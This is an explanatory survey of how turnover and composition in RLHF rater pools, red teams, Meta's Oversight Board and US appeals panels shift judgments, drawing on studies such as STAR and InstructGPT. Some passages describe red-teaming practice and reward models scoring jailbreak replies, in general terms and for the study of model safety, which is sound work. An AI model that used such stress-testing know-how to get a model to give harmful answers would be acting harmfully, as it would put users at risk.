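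Gölz and colleagues put limits on how much the average user could lose when a single reward model is trained on everyone's choices. They describe that model as serving a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain those choices. If people choose the best possible answer over the worst about 99 percent of the time, and each person compares only one pair, no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the average satisfaction that full knowledge of everyone's tastes would allow. As people's choices become more decisive, the worst case for ordinary reward-model training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. These are deliberately awkward cases, so we can infer little from them about a typical pool.

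The Pell Grant example also shows why including a few members of every group may not be enough. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes diversity, a wide range of relevant differences in the pool, from representation, a rough match to the population's proportions. Even in a pool with both, other raters' judgments could easily outweigh those of the low-income students during training.

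Whether this is unfair depends on what the raters are for. According to the same paper, complaints about the mix are misplaced if raters are there to extend the designers' own judgment to more cases. In that case, newcomers should presumably learn the designers' standard. If raters have some authority to decide on behalf of the public, the mix directly affects fairness.

### Models tuned on one group at a time

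*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the mix of raters affects a model by training models on different people's ratings. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. Some replies were very offensive because they came from a model without safety filters.

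The researchers then tuned seven small open models on the ratings of one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' replies from 0 to 1.

| Whose ratings | Quality scored | Gap between the tuned models | Effect of tuning on all participants' ratings |
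|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.083 |
| White compared with Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.083 |
| Women compared with men | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the gaps are 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points.) The gaps in emotional awareness are more than half the size of the improvement from tuning on everyone's ratings, while the gap in toxicity is about a seventh of the corresponding effect. Tuning on women's toxicity ratings did not measurably change emotional awareness, so the groups' ratings seem to have affected only the quality they had rated.

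These figures come from replacing one group completely with another. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, raising the share of women from 50 to 60 percent would lower the toxicity score by only about 0.0035. This suggests that a slight shift in the gender balance would not greatly change a model on average, although results on individual questions could still reverse.

The gaps in emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants rated the original replies higher on this quality than liberal and White participants did, but the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. These participants may have accepted replies that the others rejected, while GPT-4o-mini, the AI grader, applied a standard closer to that of the others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts in 85 percent of cases on a sample of 50 replies, but two experts can't represent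 every group's idea of emotional awareness. The results are stronger evidence that the models differed than that one group's ratings taught a model more emotional awareness.

The participants' own ratings differed moderately. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's, so if half of the women called a reply toxic, about 45 percent of the men would. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

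People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A company that replaces a departing conservative rater with another conservative can't expect the same judgments.

How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement had a bigger effect than the raters' gender. About three people on average rated each reply, and they disagreed 85 percent of the time. Tuning on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and averaging them for each reply lowered it by 0.229. A majority vote lowered it by only 0.158, little better than the 0.146 from picking one person's rating at random. These two results may be similar because a vote among three people on a five-point scale often ends in a tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. Keeping only unanimous ratings lowered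 toxicity by 0.039, but it threw away most of the data.

When the rater pool changes, majority votes exaggerate the differences between cohorts. Suppose 40 percent of one cohort and 60 percent of the next would call a borderline reply toxic. If three raters vote on it, the majority will call it toxic about 35 percent of the time with the first cohort and 65 percent with the second. The 20-point gap becomes a 30-point gap, and larger panels would widen it further. Keeping every rating avoids this at the labelling stage, though later training can still exaggerate the difference.

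The training algorithm mattered even more. When Ali and colleagues trained models for both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while another method lowered it by 0.020. All the prompts concerned gender, a topic on which men and women might be unusually likely to disagree, and the sample had few conservatives or older people. The gaps could be quite different for medical advice or jokes.

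### Newcomers from the same source

Ordinary turnover is usually less drastic than replacing all the women with men, and a much older test resembles it more closely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, screening them for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups. They split the contractors into five groups of roughly eight people, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating which group was held out.

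The reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the people they had learned from, and 69.6 percent of those made by the unseen group. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. The contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6 percent of comparisons, so a reward model predicted the choices of someone it had not learned from nearly as well as another contractor would have.

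The researchers also hired a separate set of raters who produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. They agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original raters did, even though they had not taken the screening test, so agreement did not depend on screening, at least in this project.

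So if a company replaces some of its raters with others from the same source, most of what its reward model has learned should still apply. But the newcomers in the study came from the same two vendors, and the test covered all sorts of requests, many for stories, ideas or rewriting. An overall accuracy of 69.6 percent could therefore hide sharp disagreement about a few sensitive topics. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree. The five groups also belonged to the same team, so the test could not detect a change in standards from one year to the next.

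### Two studies that found less influence

Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared how different groups of raters responded to their dilemmas. The 550 raters gave about 23,000 judgments, ten for each dilemma, on options that expressed or opposed empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotional control. For example, a user might ask whether to admit to a worried team that they too fear layoffs. The groups made similar choices. Women chose the empathetic action 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent, and the figure was 42 percent for raters in both the United States and England.

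This is more consistent with the findings of Ali and colleagues than it first appears. They also found no significant difference between men and women in ratings of emotional awareness. Those ratings differed by politics and ethnicity, and Taubenfeld and colleagues don't break down their results by either. The largest gap between the main groups in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study was in empathy, which raters aged 18 to 34 chose 47 percent of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose 41 percent. In terms of odds, that gap is about as large as the one Ali and colleagues found between conservatives and liberals in ratings of emotional awareness.

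Groups with equal averages could also disagree about particular dilemmas, and ten raters per dilemma are too few to tell. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, and nobody trained a model on one group's choices. The study is reasonable evidence that changing the age or gender balance of such a pool won't make its advice much more empathetic overall, but it can't rule out changes on particular topics.

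Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, doubt that a group gains influence just by being large. They compared four small models with the people who had rated online comments for offensiveness, and checked how many members of each group were among the quarter of raters closest to each model. If closeness had nothing to do with background, that quarter would include about 25 percent of every group. It included only 21 or 22 percent of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group with 169 people, and about 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models acquired this slant from the text of their original training, before any human rated their answers.

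Those figures come from comparing the raters with the models' behaviour on three other datasets. When the researchers used the raters' own dataset instead, the pattern was less regular, and for one of the four models the young African men were the second-closest group. The original figures hardly changed across models and datasets. The researchers take this consistency as a sign of a shared bias, but it might also mean that their measure, which reduces each rater to three numbers, depends more on the raters than on the models.

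Lai and colleagues used existing models without training them on these people's judgments, so the size of a group had no obvious way to influence the result. Their study suggests that a model already has leanings before raters' judgments are used to train it, and that hiring more people from a neglected group may not fully correct those leanings. It does not show that ratings fail to change a model.

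### Different instructions have a larger effect

The biggest difference appeared when raters had different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which the preferred answer is the more helpful and honest one in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then ran all three on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

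| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both halves kept most of its ability to recognize helpful answers, but it preferred the harmful reply about a quarter of the time. A company that saw only the combined scores would not know they came from two opposing standards. The same could happen with a single set of instructions if raters interpreted it differently, as the researchers note. Such differences in interpretation could move a model much further than the demographic gaps in the other studies would suggest.

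Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. A company could take a drop like this as a sign that its data mixes standards, even if it never recorded who made which judgment. Judging answers by the bottom of their range made another version more cautious. It scored the harmful reply higher 13.4 percent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, 2 points below the ordinary reward model's.

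The mix of raters seems to matter most where raters apply different standards to the same answer, as with harmful requests, and for contested qualities such as emotional awareness. It matters less for general helpfulness when new raters come from the same source as the existing ones. These studies compare groups or instructions within a dataset and don't follow a real pool as its members change, so they can't show how quickly a model's norms would shift as one cohort replaced another.

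## What changes when the members of a red team or policy-review panel change?

Members of a red team choose what to attack, so when one leaves, a company can lose tests as well as opinions. Suppose the only member who knows a certain coded insult resigns. The others may never try to make the chatbot use it, or may not recognize it when the chatbot does. Either way, the team records fewer failures, and the model seems to have improved.

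Suppose the original team makes 100 attempts to draw insults out of a model. The model gives 30 bad answers, and the team recognizes 24 of them. After some members leave, the team makes 50 attempts, gets 15 bad answers and recognizes 9. Recorded failures fall from 24 to 9 although the model is the same. Dividing by the number of attempts corrects for the smaller number of attempts, but the recorded failure rate still drops from 24 to 18 percent because the new team recognizes a smaller share of the bad answers it gets.

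### Which failures a team looks for

Red teamers tend to drift towards weaknesses that they know or can easily exploit, according to *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared their own red team's conversations with those from a 2022 Anthropic project, those from a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, and those that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them by topic into 20 clusters. The percentages below come from their counts for five of the clusters.

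| Topic of conversation | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

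The Anthropic and DEF CON teams had fairly open instructions, yet each concentrated on its own few subjects. We can't attribute this to their members alone, since the projects also used different models and incentives. The STAR team concentrated on bias because it was instructed to. None of the three teams spent much time on the advice and software questions that users most often flagged, so replacing one team with another would still have left those questions largely untested.

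Weidinger and colleagues wanted to control the choice of targets. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. For each conversation, a program randomly filled in a template to specify which rule the red teamer should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to try, and what sort of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also included a group for the chatbot to target, defined by race, gender or both. The red teamer chose the topic.

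Under this system a newcomer gets the same mix of assignments as the person who left, which should make successive teams easier to compare. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar point about comparing separate red-teaming projects, but they collected all their data in one month and did not test a change of team. A red teamer's own knowledge still affects the topic and wording. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest treating the assignments as starting points in that case.

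Recruitment also limited the tests. The researchers normally sent a conversation that attacked a group to raters from that group, but they could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted, so they ended up with fewer attacks aimed at those groups. A company that used the same design and lost its few raters from one group would have to drop some tests or send them to raters from other groups.

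### What a team counts as a failure

STAR's 286 raters included some who settled disagreements between other raters. Two raters read each conversation and said whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". To test whether matching raters to the group a conversation was about made a difference, the researchers also sent some of these conversations to people outside the group.

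Matched raters found that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. For the others, the paper's text gives 30 percent, its main table 39 percent and a table in its appendix 38 percent. The breakdown by rule in the main table suggests that 30 percent is a mistake:

| Rule | Matched raters | Other raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
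| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

If the other raters found violations in 41 percent of cases under each rule, their combined figure should also be about 41 percent. (Even 39 percent is a little low, and the paper doesn't explain why.) The overall gap is therefore probably 4 to 6 points rather than 15. The gap is statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes, though this alone doesn't establish that matching matters more for hate speech.

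Only 17 percent of the conversations in this comparison were judged by both kinds of rater, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations. All the participants lived in the United States, and the test covered only race and gender.

When the researchers read a sample of the written explanations, they found differences that the percentages don't capture. Matched raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. The other raters more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence. So the two groups seem to differ in what they count as a violation as well as in how strict they are.

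Whether attackers belonged to the group under attack made no significant difference to their success. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29 percent. When the researchers counted violations of any rule, the figures were 41 percent for members and 35 percent for outsiders. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that can't match its red teamers to every group. But two teams can succeed equally often with different attacks, so similar success rates don't rule out that outsiders missed insults that members would have thought of.

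### A third opinion

When two raters differed by at least two steps on the scale, Weidinger and colleagues brought in a third as an arbitrator. The arbitrator read the conversation and both written explanations, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Many disputes were about what a rule meant. Raters disagreed about whether a story that contains stereotypes promotes them, whether a chatbot is to blame when the user tricked it into a bad answer, and, in one case, whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity. In most of the explanations the researchers read, the arbitrator weighed both sides' arguments and agreed partly with each.

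Unlike a bare score, a written reason can still explain a judgment after the person who wrote it has left. A company could use these reasons to find policy wording that keeps causing trouble, or show them to newcomers as examples. STAR did not use them in these ways. Its instructions told arbitrators that neither rater would learn of their decision, which may have encouraged frankness but meant that the raters couldn't learn from it. An arbitrator's view on fictional stories also did not become a rule for later stories.

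Arbitration would also miss some changes in a team's standard. The opposite verdicts "probably broken" and "probably not broken" didn't trigger arbitration because they are only one step apart. A new cohort that all shared an unusual reading of a rule wouldn't trigger it either. The researchers defend the method by pointing to the quality of the explanations, but they did not check whether a different arbitrator would have reached the same verdict.

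A record of past reasoning could be especially useful to inexperienced teams. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. More than half had under a year's experience, and nobody had more than four years. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. Their experience might be short because people leave quickly, or just because the work is new. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the researchers found participants partly through each other's contacts. They report that organizations sideline some vulnerable red teamers, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users can go unnoticed until a product is released. They also cite earlier research on responsible-AI teams, which found that reorganizations disrupted institutional memory and working relationships.

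### Five members from a changing board

Unlike most policy panels, the Oversight Board publishes its reasoning. Meta set up the board to review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It has operated since 2020, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Its members mostly judge what people post rather than what a chatbot answers, and they aim to decide a standard case within 90 days. Their experience is therefore a better guide to a small policy panel than to raters who score answers in bulk.

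Under the Oversight Board's (2025) bylaws, a standard case goes to five members, at least one of them from the region that the post mainly affects. Assignment is otherwise random among available members. All five must vote, and a majority is enough if they can't reach consensus. They then circulate a draft decision to the whole Board, which can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

This last step matters because a random panel can easily disagree with the body it comes from. Suppose a board has 20 members, of whom 12 would allow a certain kind of post and 8 would remove it. There are 15,504 possible panels of five, ignoring the regional rule, and those with at least three members who would allow the post number

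C(12,3) × C(8,2) + C(12,4) × C(8,1) + C(12,5) = 6,160 + 3,960 + 792 = 10,912

That is about 70 percent, so roughly three panels in ten would remove a post that most of the board would allow. If two of the 12 left and their replacements took the opposite view, the board would split 10 to 10 and a random panel would be equally likely to allow or remove the post.

Approval by the whole board can correct an unlucky draw of panel members if the board is willing to reject a colleague's draft. It does not prevent a change in the board's own majority. If four of the 12 were replaced by people who would remove the post, the new majority could use the same power to reject drafts from panels that followed the old view. The whole Oversight Board also does not vote on expedited decisions, which have a 30-day limit, or on summary decisions, in which Meta has already admitted its mistake.

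Other rules slow the change in membership. Facebook's (now Meta's) *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) staggers appointments and lets members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. If all the members of a 20-person board stayed for nine years, about two would leave each year. Members who have fulfilled their contracts and want another term get one automatically, and the trustees may not remove anyone because of how they decided a case. Sitting members also vote on candidates for empty seats, which probably helps preserve the Board's approach, whether good or bad.

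The charter also gives earlier decisions "precedential value", and members should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. A panel need not follow persuasive precedent, unlike the binding precedent of some courts. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), staff note relevant earlier decisions before a committee chooses which cases to hear, so a new member does not have to know them already.

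### Does the Board follow its own decisions?

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) calls the Board's use of its own precedent "perfunctory". Her clearest example is a series of three cases about warning screens, which cover a disturbing image until the user clicks through.

In June 2022 the Board approved a warning screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan because it placed no undue burden on viewers. Five months later it rejected one over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in Ukraine because the screen inhibited free expression and was unnecessary. It cited the Sudan decision but did not discuss it. In June 2023 it approved a screen over a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. It acknowledged the Ukraine decision and briefly suggested that the Ukraine image had been less graphic.

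Douek concedes that the three outcomes may be compatible, since a more graphic image could justify a screen. But she objects that the Board didn't work this out when it decided the Ukraine case, which left Meta's moderators to guess where the line was. She also describes an opinion in which the Board told Meta to keep removing COVID-19 misinformation but did not mention an early decision that had restored such a post because the harm was not "imminent" enough.

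Douek thinks differences between panels "no doubt" explain some of the incoherence. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The Board keeps the names of panel members secret for their safety, and its opinions are unsigned. By July 2023 it had mentioned a minority view in only 14 of 39 cases, usually briefly and without saying how many members disagreed. Readers therefore can't tell whether a precedent had the support of all five panel members or just three, and researchers can't compare a member's votes across successive cases, as they do with judges.

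Chance in the choice of panel can't be the whole explanation either. The charter required panels to circulate their decisions to every member before publication, so the rest of the Board could have asked how the Ukraine decision fitted with the one on Sudan. Either nobody asked, or asking made no difference to the text. Circulating a draft may do little for consistency unless someone has the job of comparing it with earlier decisions.

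The Board's method has been much steadier. Douek notes that it routinely applies the same three-part test from human rights law, under which a restriction must be clear in the rules, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The Board cites its own past practice as a reason to keep using the test. But two panels applying it can still disagree about whether a warning screen is necessary, as the Sudan and Ukraine cases show.

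She critically reads selected cases but doesn't count how often the Board departs from precedent. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, analysed 147 of the Board's decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found no significant difference in outcomes by language or region. The comparison of how often the Board overturned Meta covered only 72 fully reviewed cases, so it could have missed moderate differences. It also tested consistency across languages and regions, not across changes in membership. The Board could treat English and Arabic posts equally well in any given year and still judge both differently after its members changed.

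### Panels in 2026

The Oversight Board was still active in late 2026. Its list of *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes that year's case 43, in which the board overturned Meta's decision about an AI-generated video of a female campaigner. On October 20, its co-chairs issued a statement on election integrity that addressed Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

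Meta's Oversight Board has also moved beyond single posts to consider a ban on an entire account, in a decision that MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) covered in June. It upheld the ban because the account had threatened a journalist, but criticized how Meta disables accounts. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, the Board made no formal recommendations because this was something of a test case, though it did point out possible improvements. Later panels will therefore be able to consult its reasoning but will have no agreed set of changes to build on.

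Few companies have anything similar. Chala describes councils at TikTok and Spotify that advise on policy but don't rule on individual cases or publish reasoned decisions. Twitter had such a council until it dissolved it in 2022, an extreme form of turnover. None of the bodies in that comparison rules on a chatbot's answers.

When AI companies publish details of such work, they usually cover a single project. Weidinger and colleagues give the backgrounds of STAR's participants, the instructions and many of the arguments between raters, but not the full set of rules the participants applied, which are part of a private Google policy. If a later team judged the same conversations differently, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the difference came from the new raters or from a change in the policy.

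## How far do court decisions depend on which judges sit on the panel?

The US courts of appeals, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, name the three judges who decide a case and record who dissented. Researchers can therefore follow a judge across many panels and see whether that judge votes differently when sitting with different colleagues.

The US courts of appeals hear appeals from federal trial courts and agencies. Twelve of them each cover a region, called a circuit, and each draws its panels mainly from its own judges, whom presidents appoint for life. The courts of appeals decided about 50,000 cases in 2020 (Cohen 2024, *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*). The Supreme Court decided about 70, so a panel's decision is nearly always final.

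Courts of appeals are a natural experiment because they assign judges and cases to panels more or less by chance. If similar cases come out differently before different kinds of panels, the judges are probably the reason. Researchers usually measure judges' leanings by the party of the president who appointed them, which is crude but available for every judge.

Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, gives an example from June 2007. A Fourth Circuit panel ruled that the government could not indefinitely imprison a legal resident it suspected of being an enemy combatant. Bill Clinton had appointed the two judges in the majority, and George W. Bush had appointed the dissenter. The circuit's bench was evenly split between Democratic and Republican appointees at the time, so a different panel could easily have ruled the opposite way.

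### What the draw does by itself

Suppose a court has nine judges, who split five to four on some question. There are 84 ways to choose three of them. The smaller side has a majority on a panel that includes two of its four judges and one of the other five, or three of its four. The number of such panels is

C(4,2) × C(5,1) + C(4,3) = 30 + 4 = 34

The smaller side therefore controls 34 of the 84 possible panels, or about 40 percent. If one judge from the larger side retires and the replacement takes the opposite view, the share of panels that side controls falls from about 60 percent to about 40 percent.

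Real benches have changed by more than that. By Cohen's count, Republican appointees fell from 69 percent of full-time appeals judges in 1990 to 49 percent in 2000. If panels of three had been drawn at random from a single pool of all these judges, the share of panels with a Republican majority would have fallen from 77 to 49 percent, a drop of 28 points compared with 20 points for the bench as a whole.

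In these calculations, each judge votes the same way regardless of who else is on the panel. A panel effect is the influence of colleagues on a judge's vote, and it could make decisions depend either more or less on which judges are drawn.

### Voting beside allies and opponents

Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2003), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected 4,488 published decisions, with 13,464 individual votes, from 13 areas of law where they expected the political parties to disagree. They coded each vote as liberal or conservative. For example, a vote for someone who claimed sex discrimination counted as liberal.

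The party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did. Averaged over the 13 areas, Democratic appointees voted liberally 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. Judges of both parties taken together voted liberally 52 percent of the time when they sat with two Democratic appointees and 39 percent when they sat with two Republican appointees.

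The table gives the percentage of liberal votes in six of the areas (R stands for Republican appointees and D for Democratic appointees).

| Area | R with two R | R with two D | D with two R | D with two D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex discrimination | 31 | 42 | 42 | 75 |
| Affirmative action | 37 | 65 | 61 | 82 |
| Disability discrimination | 18 | 42 | 32 | 50 |
| Industry challenges to environmental rules | 27 | 63 | 63 | 72 |
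| Abortion | 50 | 53 | 68 | 73 |
| Death penalty | 19 | 24 | 40 | 37 |

In the first four areas, judges who sat with two appointees of the other party voted more like them, enough to erase or even reverse the difference between the parties. A Republican appointee with two Democratic colleagues was more likely to side with a disabled plaintiff than a Democratic appointee with two Republican colleagues was. The parties differed most when judges sat with two appointees of their own party. In sex discrimination cases, Democratic appointees sided with the plaintiff 75 percent of the time on all-Democratic panels, but no more than half the time when the panel included a Republican appointee.

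These percentages could mislead because they combine different circuits. A circuit with many Democratic appointees supplies more of the all-Democratic panels, and its cases may not resemble those elsewhere. Sunstein and colleagues therefore also ran regressions that adjusted for the circuit and the area of law, and both the judge's own party and the party of the other judges on the panel remained highly significant.

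In abortion and death-penalty cases, by contrast, a judge's party mattered a good deal, but the other judges on the panel made no significant difference. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges hold such firm views on these subjects that they vote the same way whoever else is on the panel. That is plausible, but they had only 101 abortion cases and 181 death-penalty cases, so they could have missed a modest influence.

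In three other areas, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman found that neither the appointing president's party nor a judge's colleagues on the panel had a significant effect on votes. These were criminal appeals, takings (claims that the government has taken private property without fair payment) and federalism (challenges to Congress's power to regulate commerce). In the federalism cases, Republican appointees voted to uphold the challenged law 95 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 99 percent. The researchers could not tell whether legal doctrine was too clear to leave room for disagreement or the two parties' appointees agreed on the principles. Their 2004 article reports the same exceptions as their draft.

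They also checked whether counting votes could explain the results without any influence between colleagues. In the areas where panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 51 percent. If judges voted independently at those rates, all-Democratic panels would reach a liberal result about 24 points more often than all-Republican ones. The actual gap was 35 points. Using only those areas overstates the general gap, but the same calculation for all 13 areas gives about 19 points, against an actual 27. Vote counting alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the individual rates already include whatever influence colleagues had.

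### Do allies push each other further?

Sunstein and colleagues think that like-minded judges polarize, meaning that discussion moves them further in the direction they already favoured. They cite experiments and research on juries. When jurors are inclined to award punitive damages, the jury typically awards significantly more than its median member wanted before deliberating.

In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) found that judges in the minority tend to go along with the majority and that a panel's composition matters, but they found no polarization. They tested their hypotheses on several databases, including one based on the votes that Sunstein and colleagues collected, so the two groups' disagreement can't be explained only by which cases each studied.

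Court records don't show how a judge would have voted alone. Democratic appointees side with the plaintiff in 75 percent of sex discrimination cases when they sit only with each other, and in half or fewer when a Republican appointee is on the panel. The first figure may be high because like-minded judges encouraged each other, or the second may be low because the Republican appointee held the other two back. A jury study can avoid this problem by asking jurors for their own views before they deliberate.

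The evidence for conformity is stronger than the evidence for polarization. Judges clearly vote differently among allies than among opponents, but this does not necessarily mean that sitting with allies makes them more extreme.

### How often one-party panels sit

A gap between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels matters less if such panels are rare. Kastellec estimated their frequency from about 20,000 cases decided between 1925 and 2004. Since the mid-1950s, roughly 70 to 80 percent of panels have included appointees of both parties.

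One party sometimes held the presidency for so long that its presidents appointed most of the judges. When Harry Truman left office in 1953, after twenty years of Democratic presidents, Democratic appointees held 84 percent of the seats. In the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, every judge from 1945 to 1953 was a Democratic appointee. Since then, larger benches and more frequent changes of party in the White House have kept most panels mixed, even though no rule requires it.

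In the 13 areas that Sunstein and colleagues studied, all-Republican panels reached a liberal result 34 percent of the time and all-Democratic panels 61 percent. When one judge came from the other party, the figures were 39 and 50 percent. Most appeals go to mixed panels, so the difference the draw makes is usually closer to 11 percentage points than to 27.

The gap between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels is recent. Kastellec examined about 11,500 published decisions from 1961 to 2002, chosen at random rather than from contested fields. From 1981 to 1985, both kinds of panel reached a liberal result about 45 percent of the time. By 2000 to 2002, Republican panels did so 29 percent of the time and Democratic panels 52 percent. Over the same period, judges' votes began to depend on who else sat on the panel, mostly among Democratic appointees. In 2000 to 2002, replacing one Democratic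 appointee with a Republican on an all-Democratic panel made a liberal result 17 percentage points less likely, while adding a Democratic appointee to a Republican panel made no clear difference.

Kastellec suggests that presidents began to pay more attention to ideology when choosing judges, and notes that Congress was also becoming more polarized. So for at least twenty years, these courts drew their panels at random from a bench with appointees of both parties, and the parties' panels hardly differed. Drawing people at random makes decisions unpredictable only to the extent that the people in the pool disagree.

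### Routine cases

Cohen studied about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020, going far beyond contested fields. Courts of appeals leave most of their opinions unpublished, and researchers had mostly ignored these. Since each panel decides whether to publish its own opinion, researchers who study only published cases could mistake a difference in what panels publish for a difference in what panels decide.

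As a simple way to compare outcomes across so many cases, she looked at how often the weaker party won. In about 550,000 cases, one party seemed weaker, such as a prisoner facing the prison authorities or an individual suing a company. The table shows the percentage of these cases that the weaker party won, before any adjustment.

| Type of case | Cases | Three R | Two R, one D | One R, two D | Three D |
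|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal appeals | 199,000 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Prisoners | 125,000 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Immigration | 57,000 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Individuals against institutions | 102,000 | 25 | 27 | 29 | 33 |
| Private parties against the US government | 56,000 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| All, including petitions made directly to these courts | 553,000 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |

After adjusting for the circuit, the year and other factors, Cohen found that replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raised the weaker party's chance of winning from 13 to 20 percent. She describes this as a 53 percent increase. It amounts to 7 more wins in every 100 cases, and the weaker party still usually lost.

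The relative increase was about the same in civil cases on contested subjects as in other civil cases. It was also about the same in published and unpublished cases, at 45 and 47 percent. But the weaker party already won much more often in published cases, so the increase there was about 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 in unpublished cases. Panel composition therefore changes a larger share of outcomes in published decisions, which guide later panels.

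Cohen's results also cast doubt on one of the exceptions. Sunstein and colleagues found no party difference in 1,176 criminal appeals, but the gap of about 5 points that Cohen found in nearly 200,000 cases is easy to miss in a sample as small as theirs.

About 80,000 other cases involved parties that seemed equally strong, such as two companies. In these cases, panels with more Democratic appointees were somewhat more likely to overturn the lower court's decision. Cohen found that a panel's composition helps predict outcomes in the kinds of cases that make up more than 90 percent of the total.

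Cohen's estimates show the same asymmetry as Kastellec's. Replacing the judges on an all-Republican panel with Democratic appointees, one at a time, raises the weaker party's chance by about 1.2, then 2.2, then 3.5 points. If Democratic and Republican appointees differed only in how often they favour the weaker party, and judges voted independently, the steps would be nearly equal, at about 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5 points. Cohen concludes that a lone Republican appointee restrains two Democratic ones more than a lone Democratic appointee restrains two Republican ones. The asymmetry could also arise if Democratic appointees vary more in their views, because a lone Republican appointee would then find a second vote more easily. That can't fully explain it, though, because Kastellec found that Democratic appointees' own votes changed with their colleagues.

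### What unanimous decisions don't prove

Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of the appeals court in Washington, DC, argued that politics has little to do with most of appeals judges' work. One of their main reasons was that these judges hardly ever dissent. If appointees of both parties keep agreeing, they are presumably following the law.

About 97 percent of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous. When she analysed only those, outcomes still varied with the panel's composition. Three judges may all decide a case one way when three others would all have decided it the other way.

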